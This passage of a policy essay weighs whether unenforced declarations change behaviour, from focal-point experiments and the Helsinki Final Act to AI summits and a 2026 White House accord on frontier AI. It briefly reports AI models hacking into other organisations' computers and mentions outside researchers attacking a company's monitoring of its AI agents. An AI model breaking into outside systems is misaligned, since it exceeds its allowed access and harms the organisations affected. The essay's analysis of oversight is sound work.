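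In a later experiment that McAdams cites, pairs of players tried to choose the same option out of three. They succeeded 40 percent of the time without help and 98 percent of the time when the experimenters suggested a choice. Suggestions can work even when the players' interests partly conflict. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, used a game in which each player wants the other to back down but both do badly if neither does. Players tended to reach the outcome that a message highlighted, even when a random mechanical process had picked the message.

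Whether a declaration can do the same for AI companies depends on what they gain by ignoring it. Suppose two companies each decide whether to delay a launch for safety tests. Each gains 3 if both delay and 1 if both launch early. If only one delays, it gains 0 and its rival gains 2. If a company thinks its rival will delay with probability x, it expects to gain 3x from delaying and 2x + (1 − x) from launching early, so it should delay if x is above one half. A joint declaration that raises x from 40 to 60 percent would therefore change its decision without any penalty. But if a company gained 5 by launching alone, it would do better by launching early whatever its rival did, so the declaration would not change its decision.

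McAdams accepts that the second kind of problem may need sanctions. He also acknowledged that the experiments available in 2000 had not tested law itself. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer is more sceptical about laws without force. According to Nadler (2017), he thinks that when law changes people's decisions, it is almost always because of its coercive power.

AI companies probably share an interest in some of the matters summits discuss, such as a common format for reporting incidents. But holding back a profitable model while rivals release theirs is much closer to the case where launching alone is worth 5.

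### Changing norms

A statement might also change what people think a respectable company does. In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) argues that legislators can use legal statements to change social norms, but should judge those statements by their consequences and reject harmful ones, however noble they seem. His *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996) argues that a few people who campaign for a new norm can sometimes start a cascade, because many people follow the existing norm without much allegiance to it.

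A summit declaration can change the behaviour of companies it doesn't directly persuade. Suppose Company A publishes its safety tests regardless of what others do, B will publish once two others have, C once three have, and D once four have. Company E has no strong view and doesn't publish. While only A publishes, none of the others will start. But if a declaration persuades E to publish, B will follow, then C, then D.

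If B had been waiting for three others, the cascade would have stopped at E. Outsiders rarely know these thresholds beforehand, so the theory is better at explaining past changes than predicting new ones. Sunstein left the empirical questions open.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The best-known case of an unenforced statement with large consequences is the *Helsinki Final Act* of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE). Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in August 1975. The Soviet leadership wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and in exchange it accepted passages on human rights, family reunification and the flow of information. The Act was not a treaty, and its language on information was especially soft. Governments would "make it their aim" to ease the spread of news and "express their intention" to help foreign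 journalists.

Few people expected much from these provisions. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said the Soviets could write them "in Swahili" for all the difference they would make (Pap, 2025, *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*). Ronald Reagan complained that the Act put an American "stamp of approval" on Soviet domination, according to the think tank CEPA (2025). NATO's first report on the subject (1975) found that the Eastern governments had taken only a few steps.

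Two procedural promises in the Helsinki Final Act turned out to matter. Every government agreed to publish the text at home, so citizens could quote it to officials. Governments also agreed to follow-up work to monitor what they had done, according to a US briefing paper in the Ford Library. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record Soviet breaches. The Czechoslovak activists of Charter 77 invoked the Act in January 1977. At the follow-up meeting in Belgrade later that year, the US delegation raised individual cases in public.

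Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the Helsinki Final Act's human rights norms contributed directly to the fall of communism. In a later lecture, *Transnational dynamics of human rights violation and protection* (2014), he explains that such norms can work because governments want acceptance from other governments and cannot completely hide their records or stop their citizens from finding allies abroad. Activists can therefore use a government's own words to recruit support and put pressure on it.

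There is very strong evidence that the Act helped to create the monitoring groups, since they organised themselves around its text. Dissidents were active before 1975 and could have cited UN agreements instead, but without the Act they probably would not have had a series of international meetings at which to present their findings.

The link from these groups to the revolutions of 1989 is much less certain. By 1982 the security services had crushed organised dissent across most of the Eastern bloc. Pap describes research by the historian Douglas Selvage, who found that the services could not eliminate the international network. Western campaigners kept lobbying, and Communist governments needed Western economic help and arms control agreements. In the cost-of-breach condition, the Act raised p, but much of R came from trade and security.

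Albania offers a rough comparison, as the only Communist state in Europe that stayed out of the Helsinki process. Its regime still gave up one-party rule in December 1990, about a year after most of the others. This suggests that economic decline and the example of other countries could bring down a Communist government that had promised nothing at Helsinki. It does not show that the Act was unimportant, because Albanians had just watched their neighbours' governments collapse.

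Thomas has since become more cautious about the general theory. In the lecture he says that the effects of human rights agreements depend on far more conditions than he and his colleagues recognised in the 1990s. Foreign pressure works best on new or partial democracies and on governments vulnerable to sanctions, while stable autocracies require other methods.

### The paradox of empty promises

A single dramatic case cannot show what usually happens. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 countries between 1976 and 1999. They counted how many of six UN human rights treaties each government had ratified and graded its record on killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale. Unlike a summit declaration, these treaties were legally binding, but they were weakly enforced.

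Governments that ratified more human rights treaties tended to be more repressive, even after adjustments for wealth, democracy and past conduct, while those whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations tended to be less so. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the paradox of empty promises. A government ratifies a treaty for show, and may even use it as cover for repression, but the treaty helps to legitimise campaigners' demands for human rights.

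Their estimates for an average autocracy give the chance of widespread repression:

| Links to international organisations | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 46% |
| Strong | 24% | 37% |

The figures support the pessimistic half of the paradox better than the optimistic half. An autocracy that had ratified all six treaties and had strong links had a 37 percent chance of widespread repression, compared with 32 percent for one with neither. The model estimated the effects of treaties and links separately, so it did not test whether campaigners achieved more where a government had ratified. Repression may also explain the lack of links, because repressive governments may stop their citizens from joining foreign organisations.

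The finding that treaties are associated with worse conduct is not secure either. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, the estimate fell by half and lost statistical significance. Human rights monitors have also become stricter, so their reports can make a government's record look stable or worse when it has improved. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, identified this as a likely reason for the finding. After he corrected for it, countries that had ratified treaties had better records than those that had not. Journalist's Resource, summarising his earlier work on the torture convention, notes that better-behaved governments may be more likely to ratify, the treaty may have improved conduct, or both may be true.

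Ratifying a treaty is weak evidence that a government behaves well, but it doesn't prove that the government is hypocritical. Watchdogs are also raising their standards for AI companies, so a company that discloses as much in 2026 as it did in 2023 may get a lower score.

### What the AI summits left behind

Critics have used AI commitments much as the Moscow group used the Final Act. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Without the commitments, they could have called the delay irresponsible but not a broken promise.

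The four summits so far differed considerably in what governments and companies signed:

| Summit | Who signed | Main promises | What outlasted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Joint work to understand the risks of the most capable models | The International AI Safety Report and national safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, with separate commitments from 16 companies | Cooperation between institutes; company safety frameworks | A network of institutes and most of the promised frameworks |
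| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Current AI, a foundation with $400 million in initial pledges |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | Wider access to AI, skills and voluntary sharing of safety tools | Too early to tell |

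The Bletchley signatories acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Paris statement said far less about severe risks, but the United States and the United Kingdom still refused to sign it. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. In New Delhi the list of signatories grew again, but the declaration focused more on access and development than on danger. This roughly fits the depth argument about treaties, that a text that requires less can attract more signatures.

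In 2025 Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their network dropped "safety" from its name that December. The institutes continued to test models, but they depend on companies for access. In 2026 Anthropic kept a new Claude model out of British pre-release testing, according to eWeek.

Much of this would probably have existed without the summits. The British government had already given a task force on advanced AI £100 million in April 2023, and at the Bletchley summit it turned the task force into its safety institute. The American institute grew out of an executive order President Biden signed two days before the summit opened. The summits may have hurried both governments, because governments like to have something to announce at them, but neither institute depended on the declaration.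 The network is less likely to have formed without the Seoul summit, where ten governments and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety.

Of the summits' results, the scientific report can most plausibly be credited to a summit itself. Governments at Bletchley backed it, Yoshua Bengio led it, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, so some international assessment would probably have come eventually without Bletchley. On that comparison, Bletchley brought it forward by at least fifteen months. There is little evidence on whether the report has changed any company's or government's decisions.

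### From voluntary framework to legal duty

The idea of publishing a safety framework has travelled further than anything else from this period. It took a little over two years to go from one company's policy to a legal duty:

- **September 2023.** Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **October 2023.** Before Bletchley, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and six did so.
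- **February 2024.** California's state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required large developers to write and follow a safety protocol.
- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks.
- **September 2024.** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice.
- **July 2025.** The EU's code of practice included a framework among its requirements for developers of the most capable models.
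- **September 2025.** Newsom signed SB 53, which made frameworks compulsory in California from January 2026. New York and Illinois later passed laws of their own.

Legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. This is good evidence that the voluntary practice influenced the law. Legislators could point to documents companies were already producing, which made it harder to argue that the requirement was impossible or ruinous.

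It is weaker evidence for the Seoul pledge. Wiener introduced his first bill three months before Seoul, so the idea was already present in California. The pledge probably spread the practice from a handful of companies to a dozen or more, and so made the claim about best practice believable.

The pledge's main weakness also carried over into the law, because each company still sets its own thresholds and no general rule bans deploying a model whose risks are too high. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring outside audits and requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators can pass a law more easily if it copies existing practice, but such a law may require little beyond what companies already do.

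### When a pledge takes the place of a law

A pledge can also prevent a law on the same subject. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that cut pollution voluntarily so that citizens would not bother to campaign for regulation.

In an invented example, a strict law would be worth 30 to citizens, but campaigning for it would cost them 10. They would gain 20 overall, so companies can prevent the campaign by offering voluntary cuts worth at least 20. Citizens are then no worse off, and the companies avoid a law that would have cost them more. If campaigning cost 25, cuts worth only 5 would be enough. Companies therefore do more voluntarily when campaigning costs citizens less.

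Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in American data on toxic releases. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, although those states may also have differed in other ways. Their model implies that preventing a law through voluntary cuts can leave everyone better off, once the cost of the political fight is included. But it assumes that companies deliver the cuts. If citizens believe a pledge is worth 20 when it is worth 2, they stop campaigning for the law and get almost nothing. A company can also withdraw a voluntary measure after the threat of a law has passed, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, but only legislators can repeal a law.

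Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested the political step in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They ran survey experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, the groups most likely to demand or write new rules. The experiments varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured their support for government regulation. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

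Random assignment makes it hard to attribute this result to selection. But answering a survey is easier than dropping a bill, and the participants were thinking about pollution rather than AI. The finding about industry-wide programmes is still worrying for anyone organising an AI pledge, because universal participation makes a pledge useful for coordination but may also make a law seem less necessary.

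This risk is not certain to occur, since California's legislators passed SB 53 after most leading developers had published frameworks. But the law omits the audits and shutdown requirement, and a survey experiment cannot show whether legislators would have insisted on them if the companies had published nothing.

### Voluntary measures as trials

The best defence of voluntary measures is that legislators do not yet know what to require. Anthropic has revised its framework at least eight times since 2023. A statute copied from the first version would have required thresholds and tests that the company has since replaced, and could have taken years to amend. Companies can try different rules at the same time, and legislators can then adopt the ones that work.

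This defence applies only if somebody learns from the trial. Suppose one company gives outside testers 10 days with each model and another gives them 30. If both publish when the testers found each serious flaw, legislators might learn that most of these flaws turn up by day 20 and write a rule accordingly. If neither publishes anything, legislators will know no more after three years of voluntary testing than they did at the start.

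A trial also needs an end date and someone other than the companies to judge the results. The first seven companies to make the White House commitments in 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments are therefore meant to be temporary but have no deadline, so the companies could leave them in place indefinitely while arguing against every such regulation.

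### Which statements gain force

The most useful sign that an unenforced statement will change behaviour is that someone who wants it to work has something the signatory needs. The Helsinki network stayed relevant after the police had broken up its groups because Western governments could offer the Soviet bloc trade and arms control. For AI companies, the equivalent might be a government that buys their models or a legislature with a bill already drafted. A declaration is more likely to fade if its supporters can offer only praise or criticism.

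A declaration is also more likely to change behaviour if it promises at least one act that outsiders can check by a set date. The Seoul promise to publish a framework met this condition, and it has influenced later law much more than the promise to hold back dangerous models, which did not. A vague text can still have an effect if it creates a body with its own staff and budget, as Bletchley did with the scientific report, or commits the signatories to meet again and review their records.

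Regular meetings are not enough unless they review whether earlier promises were kept. The diplomats in Belgrade discussed who had kept the promises of 1975, but the Paris statement did not assess which companies had met the Seoul deadline, which had just passed. In New Delhi, leading AI companies promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027, and the companies are more likely to keep those promises if the Swiss agenda includes a list of which companies have done so.

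## Applying the whole procedure to the 2026 White House accord

The first deadlines of the September 2026 White House accord fall at the end of December, so a reader can judge it before knowing how it turns out. Writing the judgement down now makes it harder to decide later that whatever the companies did was a success.

The accord's formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of six companies: Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both joined the 2023 White House commitments and have published safety frameworks.

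The signing followed a run of incidents in which AI models got into other organisations' computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such cases, and Anthropic had reported four (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force now oversees it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

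### The four commitments and their dates

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's one-page text. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

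The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening.

| Clause | Date | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop models from hacking | Roadmap by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027, no date for working controls | Voluntary, with the verb "committed" for the standards | High on dates, low on content | None | The roadmap |
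| Empower an internal team to check the controls | Form the team by 31 December | Voluntary | High on the date, low on the team's powers | None | An announcement |
| Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December, no date for finishing an audit | Voluntary | High on hiring, low on scope | Some, though the company picks the auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
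| Give an independent board committee oversight | Meet by 31 January 2027 | Weaker, because companies "will aim to" do it | High on the date, low on what counts as independent | None outside the company | An announcement |
| Meet to update standards | None | Voluntary | Low | None | New standards, if published |

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, applies "will aim" to the whole list of steps. The White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses the phrase only for the board committee's meeting. The companies agreed to the other steps without that qualification.

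The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to measure the controls against. The board committee could meet on the day the standards are due, before any audit is finished. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

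The auditor's job seems to have shifted too. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection worked. In December the job became "to monitor model safety", which a company could read as testing its models for dangerous abilities. An auditor who did only that would not find out whether the company watches its own AI agents, which is where outside researchers found a weakness at OpenAI.

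Nobody outside the companies has a stated duty to say publicly whether they complied. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. But the December timetable has each company's own board review compliance. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who displeased him. The word "independent" therefore needs to be checked company by company.

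### What a breach would cost

Missing the date for hiring an auditor is a very different breach from releasing a model with a serious problem the auditor has found. Such a release would go against the accord's promise that companies will fix the problems their auditors identify, though the text sets no deadline for the fixes. Nobody has published figures for either breach, so the ranges here are rough judgements.

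| Term | Missing the hiring date | Releasing a model with a known, unfixed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (G) | $5 million to $50 million, for a year of fees and staff time | $140 million to $1.4 billion, for avoiding a month's delay |
| Chance of detection (p) | 80 to 95 percent, because the date is public and there are only six companies to ask | 10 to 40 percent, because no clause requires anyone to publish findings |
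| Chance of a formal penalty (q) | Close to zero | 0 to 5 percent, through state or securities law |
| Size of the penalty (S) | Up to $1 million | $1 million to $100 million |
| Other losses (R) | $50 million to $2 billion | $200 million to $3 billion |

The estimated gain from avoiding a delay assumes that a month is worth between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of a company's value. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion. At those valuations, small changes in investors' confidence change a company's value by more than any fine in the table.

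Formal penalties barely matter here, because the accord creates none and California's law enforces a company's own framework rather than a promise made at the White House. If a company copied the accord's controls into its framework, the state could then require it to follow them. Anyone who wants the accord to have legal force can check the next round of framework revisions for this change.

The range for R is wide because the government's attitude is hard to predict. In October the task force warned companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Because the Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic, a company might take such a warning seriously even though no law backs it. But on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, so he may not punish a company for releasing a model too soon.

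On these numbers, a company should hire its auditor on time. The expected loss from missing the date is at least $40 million, so only a company with costs near the top of the range would gain by missing it. The incentive to release a flawed model is stronger. At the midpoints, the company gains $770 million from the release and has an expected loss of $400 million (25 percent of $1.6 billion). If the auditor could publish adverse findings without the company's consent, p might rise to 90 percent and the expected loss to $1.44 billion, enough to deter the release. The auditor's right to publish probably matters more than any date in the timetable.

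The government may partly fill this gap. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). That should make incidents easier to detect, at least by officials. But officials would not learn from it that an auditor saw too little, or that a company ignored the auditor's findings.

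### What the signatories were already doing

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. They don't say which company had done what, but much of that information is on record.

Anthropic already had nearly everything on the list. It had a safety framework, METR had reviewed its confidential risk reports several times, and its board had a safety and risk committee. For Anthropic, the accord's depth is close to zero unless the new auditor gets more access or more freedom to publish than METR had.

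OpenAI had a framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee that can veto releases, and it had let METR and Redwood Research attack its monitoring system. The clause on an internal team could still require something new, since OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. But forming a team doesn't ensure that executives will listen to it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI could meet the 31 December deadline with a team that has no power to delay anything, and executives could dismiss that team's warnings too.

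Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and Nvidia's already required a committee to approve its riskiest models. None of the four has a public record of outside review as detailed as METR's work on Anthropic, so an auditor with real access would be a larger change for them than for Anthropic. Five of the six signatories (all but xAI) had promised outside testing in the 2023 White House commitments, but testing one model requires less of a company than an audit of all its controls.

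Outside testing was also becoming more common before the accord. In June President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The arrangement was voluntary and gave officials no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

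*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), published two weeks before the signing, described talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test models before release. An essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had prompted the talks in July. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have "employee-like access", Musk wanted rivals to test one another's models, and OpenAI was backing a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require companies to embed outside evaluators. Some of the companies that hire auditors in December would probably have hired them in 2027 even without the accord. For these companies, the accord may bring the hiring forward by a few months, and the Seoul deadline may have had a similar effect.

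Microsoft and Amazon are a small comparison group. If neither hires an auditor by the spring while Meta, xAI and Nvidia all do, the accord becomes a more likely cause of the hiring. If both hire one, we learn little from the comparison, because they might have copied the signatories or responded to the same customers and incidents.

### Does the accord stand in for a law?

Supporters see the accord as a quick way to raise standards in a field that changes too fast for legislation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it aims to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including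 in safety research. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg were more guarded, both calling it "a start".

Critics doubt that companies will police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

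Two weeks before the accord, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change companies' behaviour on their own. They need measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a requirement to fix what they find, and a clear division of responsibilities. The accord does fairly well on the last, since it gives each layer a job. But it promises fixes without a deadline, leaves the standards to the companies, and has no channel for telling the public that a model failed.

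Another objection is that the accord makes a law less likely. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the meeting that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Stan, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October.

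But Trump opposed such laws before the signing and Congress was already deadlocked, so the accord caused neither obstacle. The relevant question is whether the accord makes legislators less willing to vote for a bill. The survey experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that it could, though the absence of Microsoft and Amazon slightly weakens the claim that the whole industry has taken care of the problem.

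The accord could also help a later law pass. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and California's legislators used companies' existing frameworks as an argument for making frameworks compulsory, though they dropped audits from that bill. If six large developers have working auditors by mid-2027, it will be harder to argue that an audit requirement is impractical.

The signatories' lobbying should show which effect is stronger. If OpenAI keeps supporting mandatory outside evaluators, the objection is somewhat weaker. If signatories start citing the accord as a reason to vote against bills that require such evaluators, the objection is probably right.

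### What would count as evidence

These observations should help distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in paperwork. The second column lists results a company could produce without changing how it builds or releases models.

| What to check | Form only | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's access | Reads documents the company selects | Tests unreleased models, inspects monitoring logs and interviews staff in private |
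| Auditor's independence | The company can end the contract at will and approves every word | A fixed term, and a right to publish conclusions and disclose redactions |
| Published findings | A statement that controls work as intended | At least one serious weakness, with the date of the fix |
| Internal team | A new name for existing staff | Written power to stop a training run or release, and an example of its use |
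| Board committee | A meeting by 31 January | A recorded decision that management had opposed |
| Release decisions | Launches continue as planned | A delay that the auditor confirms and the company's older framework did not require |

A delay at Meta or xAI that followed an audit would be stronger evidence that the accord changed behaviour than a delay at OpenAI would. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing, so it was already willing to delay releases. The evidence would be stronger still if Meta or xAI lost customers to a rival while it waited.

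Some of these observations are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose a reader gives a 25 percent chance that the accord will have changed at least one decision about training or releasing a model by the end of 2027, and all six companies then hire auditors on time. If timely hiring is 90 percent likely when the accord will change a decision and 75 percent likely when it won't, the reader should raise that estimate only to about 29 percent.

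If instead a company delays a release and its auditor confirms that an audit finding was the reason, the reader's estimate should change much more. This might be 20 percent likely if the accord matters and 2 percent likely if it doesn't, since a company could credit the auditor for a delay it wanted anyway. That evidence alone would raise the estimated probability that the accord matters from 25 percent to about 77 percent.

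If no auditor has published a substantive finding by 30 June 2027, that should also lower the probability that the accord matters, from the original 25 percent to about 17 percent. This assumes that such silence is 50 percent likely if the accord matters and 80 percent likely if it does not. The fall is not larger because confidentiality would explain some silence even if the accord matters.

### A provisional verdict

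As of 6 December 2026, no deadline had passed, and no signatory seems to have named an auditor hired under the accord. The estimates below are therefore forecasts.

| Clause | Chance that all six meet the dates | What they would have done anyway | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap and minimum standards | 70 to 85 percent | Most of it, through existing frameworks | Small |
| Internal team | 85 to 95 percent | Nearly all of it | Close to none without a power to delay |
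| External auditor | 65 to 85 percent for hiring | Anthropic and OpenAI already used outside reviewers, and others might have followed | Moderate at Meta, xAI and Nvidia, smaller elsewhere |
| Board committee | 60 to 80 percent | Anthropic and OpenAI had one | Small, depending on who sits on it |
| Fixing problems that audits find | No date to meet | Some of it, under existing frameworks and ordinary liability | Small unless findings become public |

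The accord will probably change procedures at two or three signatories, most likely by bringing in outside auditors sooner or giving them a wider remit. The chance of this seems to be about 70 percent. The accord will probably not change which models signatories train or release, and the 25 percent chance given above that it will is a fair starting estimate. Confidence in both estimates is moderate, in the second case because a single strong audit contract could change it.

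Three facts raise the estimate: there are only six companies, senior officials are paying attention, and the White House has already added dates to a text that had none. But audits in the chemical and clothing industries achieved little unless someone acted on the results, and the accord does not say who would act if a board did nothing, so the estimate is not higher. Faisal also reports that communication with the task force will go through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, which may be efficient but could make it harder for officials to notice that one company has fallen behind.

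The task force may still supply what the accord lacks. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". If either leads to a rule that auditors must send serious findings to the government, the chance of detection would rise sharply, and the 25 percent estimate should rise to perhaps 40 percent. If the period ends with another statement of principles, the estimate should stay at 25 percent until the first audit contract or finding becomes public.
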